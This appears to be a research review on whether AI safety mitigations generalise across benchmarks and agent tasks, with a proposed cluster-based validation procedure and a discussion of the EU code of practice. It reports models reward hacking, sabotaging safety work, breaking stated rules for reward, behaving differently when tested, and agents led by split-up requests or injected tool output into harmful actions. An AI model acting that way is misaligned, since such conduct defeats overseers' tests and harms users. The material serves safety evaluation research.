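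The discrimination test used items from BBQ, which groups with the reasoning benchmarks when researchers compare models' accuracy. Yet harmful training shifted discrimination about as much as hostility to humanity, while scores on three capability tests fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average. An evaluator who relied on BBQ's grouping with the reasoning benchmarks would not have expected this. The comparison isn't exact, because Domingues and colleagues used only BBQ questions whose accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, and those questions may depend less on reasoning.

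### Training for good behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether good behaviour can spread as widely. The researchers used a language model to write difficult conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the intended trait. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

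The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

The researchers then used only health conversations and tested the model outside health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although none of the added conversations was about code. In the reverse experiment, they removed all health and science conversations, and scores on health tests still improved.

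The gain depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas the original reward improved seven of them. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% of the time, against 13.2% for the baseline), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered.

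The health experiment trained and tested models on different subjects, but possibly on the same trait. Rewarding a model for admitting that it cannot verify a medical study may strengthen the same honesty that a test of deception measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it part of their hypothesis. The result is good evidence that a trait can spread across subjects, but weaker evidence that training one trait improves a different one. The published error bars cover only variation between test samples, so the trait might spread less far in another training run.

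Correlations between tests across models would not have predicted such a broad effect. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107, so models' ranks on one test typically predict about 1% of the variance in their ranks on another. If models hardly differ in a trait that affects all the tests, the trait adds little to these correlations, but training that strengthens it can still improve scores on every test.

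The same training also seemed to limit the spread of bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one with the beneficial training and one without any reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, their scores fell by similar amounts (0.31 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1). On general misalignment questions, the score of the model with beneficial training fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other. The comparison did not include a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have given some of the same protection.

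### Training one value at a time

Researchers have to train traits separately to find out whether one affects another. *may research note*, on mapping the values of language models, describes an experiment that does this with nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies, not using stereotypes and not encouraging delusions. The researchers trained a separate copy of Olmo-2-7B on each prohibition and tested it on the other eight, which gave 72 measurements of how training on one prohibition affects another.

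They then compared ways to predict these measurements. Repeating the training on Olmo with different samples of the data gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the original results, which shows how much of the pattern is repeatable. Training another model, Tulu-3.1-8B, on the same prohibitions gave about 0.63. Another method used the model's internal activity and needed no training on the prohibitions. For each value, it took the average difference in activations between responses that respect the value and responses that violate it, then measured how similar these differences were between values. This gave a correlation of about 0.32. The similarity of the values' written descriptions was a worse predictor.

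A developer who wants to know which tasks a mitigation will spread to could therefore learn more by trying it on a small model than by comparing descriptions of the tasks. But the correlation of 0.63 comes from two models with similar post-training, and it may be lower for less closely related models.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Training and test questions with more similar internal representations tended to undergo more similar changes. These measurements apply to single questions, so they might detect differences between questions that clustering whole benchmarks would miss.

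### From chat to agents

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic taught models about such exploits through text, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where the exploits worked. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

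Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of models acting as agents.

Chat and agent tests differ in both format and situation, so this result doesn't show which difference limited the training. Training in conversation can still sometimes change how agents behave. The beneficial training at OpenAI reduced deceptive tool use without specifically rewarding good behaviour with tools, and in the earlier experiment by Nawal and colleagues, text-only refusal training reduced harmful web requests in three of seven models. Anthropic's safety training was harder because it had to remove behaviour that the models had already learned. If the models had learned it partly as a habit for agent tasks, chat prompts would seldom trigger it.

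Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. This reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, which suggests that misalignment depends on what the model takes cheating to mean, as well as on the cheating itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a less successful approach, in which a model was first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portray reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model then underwent reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. A possible reason is that an inoculation prompt is present every time the model cheats in training, whereas the model has to recall the documents and apply them to its own behaviour.

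### Following rules in new tasks

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted action. For example, an agent may be allowed a limited number of calls to an outside service, when extra calls would let it finish more work. Shen trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B in two ways. The task-only version earned reward only for the work. The safety-trained version lost one point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. Shen then tested both on kinds of task they had not seen in training.

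| Training tasks | Test tasks | Measure | Task-only | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing and certifying software | Allocating limited resources | Rule-breaking that paid off | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Using limited resources | Releasing work when the rules on evidence change | Finished without breaking a rule | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Using limited resources | Releasing work when an approval creates new duties | Finished without breaking a rule | 27.1% | 62.5% |

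The fall from 45.2% to 27.4% is between two trained models, so some of it may come from rule-breaking that task-only training added. The figures are based on 62 attempts per model, covering only 32 tasks. Even if the attempts were all independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

Shen also kept the rules about changing evidence the same but described the work as warehouse operations, financial settlement, manufacturing quality or public services. Across these descriptions, safety training raised the share of tasks finished without breaking a rule by 12.5 to 50.0 percentage points. The gains were 35.9 and 35.4 points in the two release tests in the table, where the rules differed. The size of the gain therefore depended heavily on the description, although part of the range could reflect how often the task-only model already followed the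 rules.

The two models trained on resource tasks had no training on changing evidence or approvals, so the safety-trained one seems to have learned something more general than a limit on resource use, perhaps to check whether a permission still applies. But Shen generated all these tasks by the same method and stated the rules in each. The training might work less well for an assistant that has to infer the rules from a customer's situation.

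### One tool and many attacks

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether safety learned with one tool carries over to others. It studies attacks that split a harmful request into steps that look harmless. For example, a user might ask an agent for a function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns a folder name, and finally ask it to combine and run them.

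Dai and colleagues' defence leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small trained component. Before each action, this component summarises the conversation so far and passes the summary to the model. To train it, they stated the harmful goal openly, recorded the model's safe response, and taught the component to produce the same response when the goal was spread over several turns. They used 55 tasks involving a file system. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with the defence.

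| Model | File system | Eight other tool domains | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.7% → 2.9% | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 78.6% → 0.0% | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75.7% → 12.9% | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% |

The file-system figures include the training tasks. In the eight other domains, such as databases, shopping sites and code repositories, the defence prevented at least 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On AgentDojo, where the attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, it prevented between 15% and 37%. The agents could still do harmless work. Dai and colleagues found no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, and the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed changed by at most about five percentage points.

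The type of attack seems to matter more than the tool. This fits the earlier finding that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's settings but often differently on tests of other threats. Grouping tests by threat might therefore be useful for both predictive and intervention transfer. However, AgentDojo also uses different agent software, so the change of format could explain some of the weaker result.

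### Choosing a defence by the similarity of models

Developers who maintain several models may also want to know whether a defence that works on one will work on another. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) mapped 79 models for this purpose in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave every model the same prompts and converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Models with similar responses are close together on the map.

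This map groups similar models by comparing their responses instead of their scores, whereas skill clusters group similar benchmarks. The map can help a developer decide which models should share a defence, but it can't show whether a defence tested on chat requests will also work on payments.

Their experiment defended models by placing a single example of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the most effective of 220 examples and then tried it on other models. Examples from nearby models tended to work better. Using the nearest model's example reduced successful attacks by about 2 percentage points more than using one from a model by the same company (p = 0.03). Examples from three well-chosen models provided most of the benefit.

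The map was more useful for predicting which models are vulnerable. Combining the map with attack results on about 50 prompts per model, instead of 2,622, identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with high accuracy. Maps based on harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as those based on a typical category of harmful prompts, so the map seems to capture a general style of responding. Helm and colleagues tested only defences that add an example to the prompt, so the results may not extend to mitigations that retrain the model.

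## How to validate a safety claim by cluster

Suppose the developer of the refusal-trained chat model has 40 safety datasets in eight clusters. Testing three from each cluster takes 24 runs and leaves 16 results to predict. Nobody seems to have followed this whole policy for a safety mitigation, but most of its steps have precedents.

### From the claim to a sample of datasets

1. State the claim. "The model is safer" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that refusal training makes this model comply with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points less often, with this system prompt and these tools. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, call this kind of statement a claim contract. Under their contract, scores hold only for a fixed set of scenarios, scoring rubric, judge and number of reruns, and for a fixed auditor (the model that plays the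 user). When they compared two models for Norwegian public services, the safer one depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk, so a claim should specify both.

2. Assemble item-level results. The evaluator needs each model's answer to each item, because a total can hide several behaviours, as HarmBench's does. Saturated datasets hide the differences between models that clustering depends on. Harder items may bring them back, but choosing newer benchmarks is no guarantee. In the study of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, and so were 42.9% of those less than two years old.

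3. Control for size, ancestry and format. The evaluator adjusts the scores for model size, keeps related models together when splitting the data, and scores a few datasets in more than one format.

4. Estimate the clusters and test their stability. Once the clusters have held up across model families, periods and tasks, the evaluator records which datasets belong to each, before anyone sees the mitigation's results. Otherwise it would be tempting to move a dataset with a bad result to another cluster. A new dataset without scores can get a provisional place from the threat it tests or, for capabilities, from its demand ratings.

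5. Sample datasets from each cluster. Developers can game a cluster if they know which three datasets represent it, because training on similar prompts may improve those three and nothing else. Someone outside the team should therefore draw the sample at random after training has finished. The evaluator should also work out what a constant answer would score on each dataset. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini, the best model at recognising safe records, had an official score only 0.012 above that of always answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer just 0.5. Short tests of about 25 items can reduce costs, but they estimate averages and are far too short to find rare failures.

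### Measuring and predicting the effect

6. Measure the mitigation's effect on each sampled dataset. The right comparison is with a copy of the model that received the same amount of ordinary training, over several training runs, and on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Repeated test runs matter too. For ordinary safety-trained models, Gautam and colleagues found that the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points (out of 100) away from the ten-run average, which is enough to hide many real effects. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this understates the error because the nine runs came from the same ten.

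Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Scores on every dataset in a cluster could then improve while behaviour in real use stayed the same, and agreement within the cluster would not reveal the problem. At least one dataset per cluster should use realistic material, such as the conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

7. Predict the datasets left out. The evaluator hides one tested dataset at a time and predicts the effect on it from the other two in its cluster. These predictions should be more accurate than the average effect over all clusters, and more accurate than predictions from random groups of datasets. Running a few of the 16 untested datasets gives a final check. If the clusters do no better than random groups, the developer has to go back to validating per dataset.

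8. Test outside the cluster. A mitigation's effect may stop at the cluster's edge or continue well past it, and only tests on the other side can show which. A new use may also fit no cluster, in which case the developer has to build a test for it. Gautam and colleagues propose three minimum checks for a test of this kind, which they tried on eight Norwegian scenarios. The test should separate a safe model from a copy with its refusal behaviour removed, and theirs did so with an AUROC of at least 0.89 when the auditor and judge were reliable. The model under test should affect the score more than the auditor or judge does. On a standard measure of effect size (partial eta squared), the figures were 0.52 for the model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Finally, scores should be stable over reruns. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the test reflects safety in Norwegian public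 services, which domain experts still have to judge.

9. Repeat when models change. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, schedules light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. A developer could rerun one dataset per cluster at these points and estimate the clusters again if the predictions start to miss.

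### The share of variation between clusters

Whether the predictions in step 7 succeed depends on how the mitigation's effects vary. The effect on a dataset is the sum of three parts: the average effect over all clusters, the cluster's departure from that average, and the dataset's departure from its cluster. Let τ_b be the standard deviation of the cluster departures and τ_w that of the dataset departures. The share of variation in effects that lies between clusters is

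τ_b² / (τ_b² + τ_w²)

Near 1, datasets in the same cluster respond almost alike. Near 0, knowing a dataset's cluster is no help. If the evaluator predicts the effect on an untested dataset from the average of n tested ones in its cluster, the standard error is

τ_w × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 accounts for the new dataset's own departure from the cluster's average, and the 1/n accounts for the error from estimating that average with n datasets. The table works through two cases with invented numbers, in percentage points except for the shares.

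| | Clusters differ a lot | Clusters differ little |
|---|---|---|
| τ_b | 10 | 5 |
| τ_w | 5 | 10 |
| Share between clusters | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard error, predicting from three datasets in the cluster | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Standard error, predicting from the average over all clusters | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Suppose the mitigation reduces harmful compliance by an average of 15 points across the three tested datasets. In the first case, the 95% range for a fourth dataset is a reduction of about 4 to 26 points, so the mitigation very probably helps there too. In the second case, the range is from a 38-point reduction to an 8-point increase, and the average over all clusters predicts the fourth dataset slightly better than the cluster does.

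A high share isn't enough on its own. If τ_b were 40 and τ_w were 20, the share would again be 0.8, but the standard error would be 23 points. The developer should therefore decide in step 1 how large an error is acceptable. Testing more datasets can't reduce the error below τ_w, which is 5 points in the first case.

The share is also hard to estimate. With three datasets from each of eight clusters, an estimate of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.95, and an estimate of 0.2 has an interval of 0 to about 0.70. These intervals overlap, so 24 runs may not be enough to show whether the clusters are useful.

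Measurement noise makes the share look smaller than it is. If a failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, with 500 items tested before and 500 after, the measured effect has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Its square, 5, adds to the true within-cluster variance, so a τ_w² of 25 would appear as 30. The evaluator should subtract this noise variance before calculating the share.

### Rare and severe failures

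A good average effect is not enough if the model occasionally makes an unauthorised payment or helps someone build a weapon. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 trials is (1 − p)^500. This equals 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 500 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.6%.

Six such datasets provide 3,000 trials without a failure, which bounds the rate at 0.1%. This bound applies to the average rate across the six datasets, but to each one only if all six share the same rate. If five never produce the failure and the sixth produces it in 0.5% of trials, there is still an 8% chance that all six tests show no failures. The evaluator would then report a bound of 0.1% for a dataset whose true rate is five times higher. The pooled trials give no bound for an untested seventh dataset unless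 it has the same rate as the others.

A high average correlation between the datasets can't justify that assumption. Correlations mostly reflect large differences between models, such as between failure rates of 5% and 40%, and would hardly change if one model's rate on one dataset rose from zero to 0.5%. A severe failure may also need a particular trigger, like the Python format that brought back misaligned answers in GPT-4o, and only some datasets might contain it.

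The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. Gautam and colleagues compared small judges with GPT-5 and found that the smallest rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or passes. With a judge that misses 44% of failures, 500 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1.1% instead of 0.6%. Their two better local judges missed about 10%, which would give a bound of about 0.7%.

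They also report the rate of critical failures separately from the average score, because a high average can hide them. Their judge rates each scenario from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and they rescale the average to a range of 0 to 100. A model scores 95 if it is perfect in 95 of 100 scenarios and fails critically, with a rating of 0, in the other five. A model rated 3 for a slight fault in every scenario scores only 75 but has no critical failures.

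Clusters can suggest where to look for severe failures, but each dataset on which one could occur needs its own trials. Bounding a failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. OpenAI found false web searches in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, and a 500-trial test would miss a failure that rare about 84% of the time.

### Validity generalisation in hiring

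Personnel psychologists faced a similar choice between testing everything and extending the evidence they already had. For much of the twentieth century, they found that the same ability test predicted job performance well in one workplace and badly in another. Many concluded that an employer had to validate a hiring test anew for every job.

In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was an artefact of small samples, unreliable performance ratings and differences in the range of people tested. A typical validity study then had about 70 workers. If the true correlation between test and performance is 0.3 everywhere, studies of that size will produce correlations from about 0.08 to 0.52 by chance. Schmidt and Hunter proposed subtracting the variation that such artefacts would produce. If little variation remained, employers could extend the result to jobs nobody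 had studied, which Schmidt and Hunter called validity generalisation.

The subtraction is the same as the correction for noise in τ_w², and it shows why an evaluator shouldn't reject a cluster just because its measured effects differ. There is also reason for caution, because Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual corrections for the range of people tested had been too large. They estimated the average validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31, down from an earlier estimate of 0.51. Ability tests still predicted performance across many jobs, but much less strongly than employers had been told.

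The parallel with AI safety is weaker in two respects. First, Schmidt and Hunter had hundreds of studies comparing test scores with later job performance, whereas safety researchers have very little data on real incidents. Second, validity generalisation extends a correlation, so it corresponds to predictive transfer. For a mitigation, a closer comparison would be whether a training course that helps in one job also helps in another.

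Hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 let an employer rely on someone else's validity study if, among other conditions, job analyses showed that workers in the two jobs did substantially the same major work.

### The EU's rule on similar models

The European Union has a comparable rule for AI, but it applies to similar models instead of similar tests. The rule is part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power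 to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The safety chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies the conditions to each risk separately. A safe reference model must meet all three of these:

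- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safety mitigations and other relevant characteristics. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

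The new model must then meet three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
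- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it can skip independent external evaluation for that risk and need not publish a summary of the report. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, also includes an exemption from giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

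Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This is reasonable for risks that grow with capability, such as help with weapons. It is less convincing for refusal or deception, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak. The benchmark condition treats a lower score as safer, which would be backwards for a test that awards points for refusing. The last condition covers differences in tendencies, but only those the developer already knows about or could reasonably suspect.

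The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the EU's list of capabilities and tendencies. They argue that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. Two models could therefore have equal scores on the chosen benchmarks and still differ in the risk being assessed.

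None of these conditions allows a developer to assume that a mitigation's result on one dataset holds for another in the same cluster. For models that need the full assessment, the code requires developers to test mitigations as broadly and deeply as their reliance on them warrants, including under attack. It also requires external validity, which a developer may support by documenting how varied the test environments are and how they differ from real use. Results from a random sample of datasets in each cluster could be part of that evidence if the developer also reports how well they predicted results on the datasets left out.
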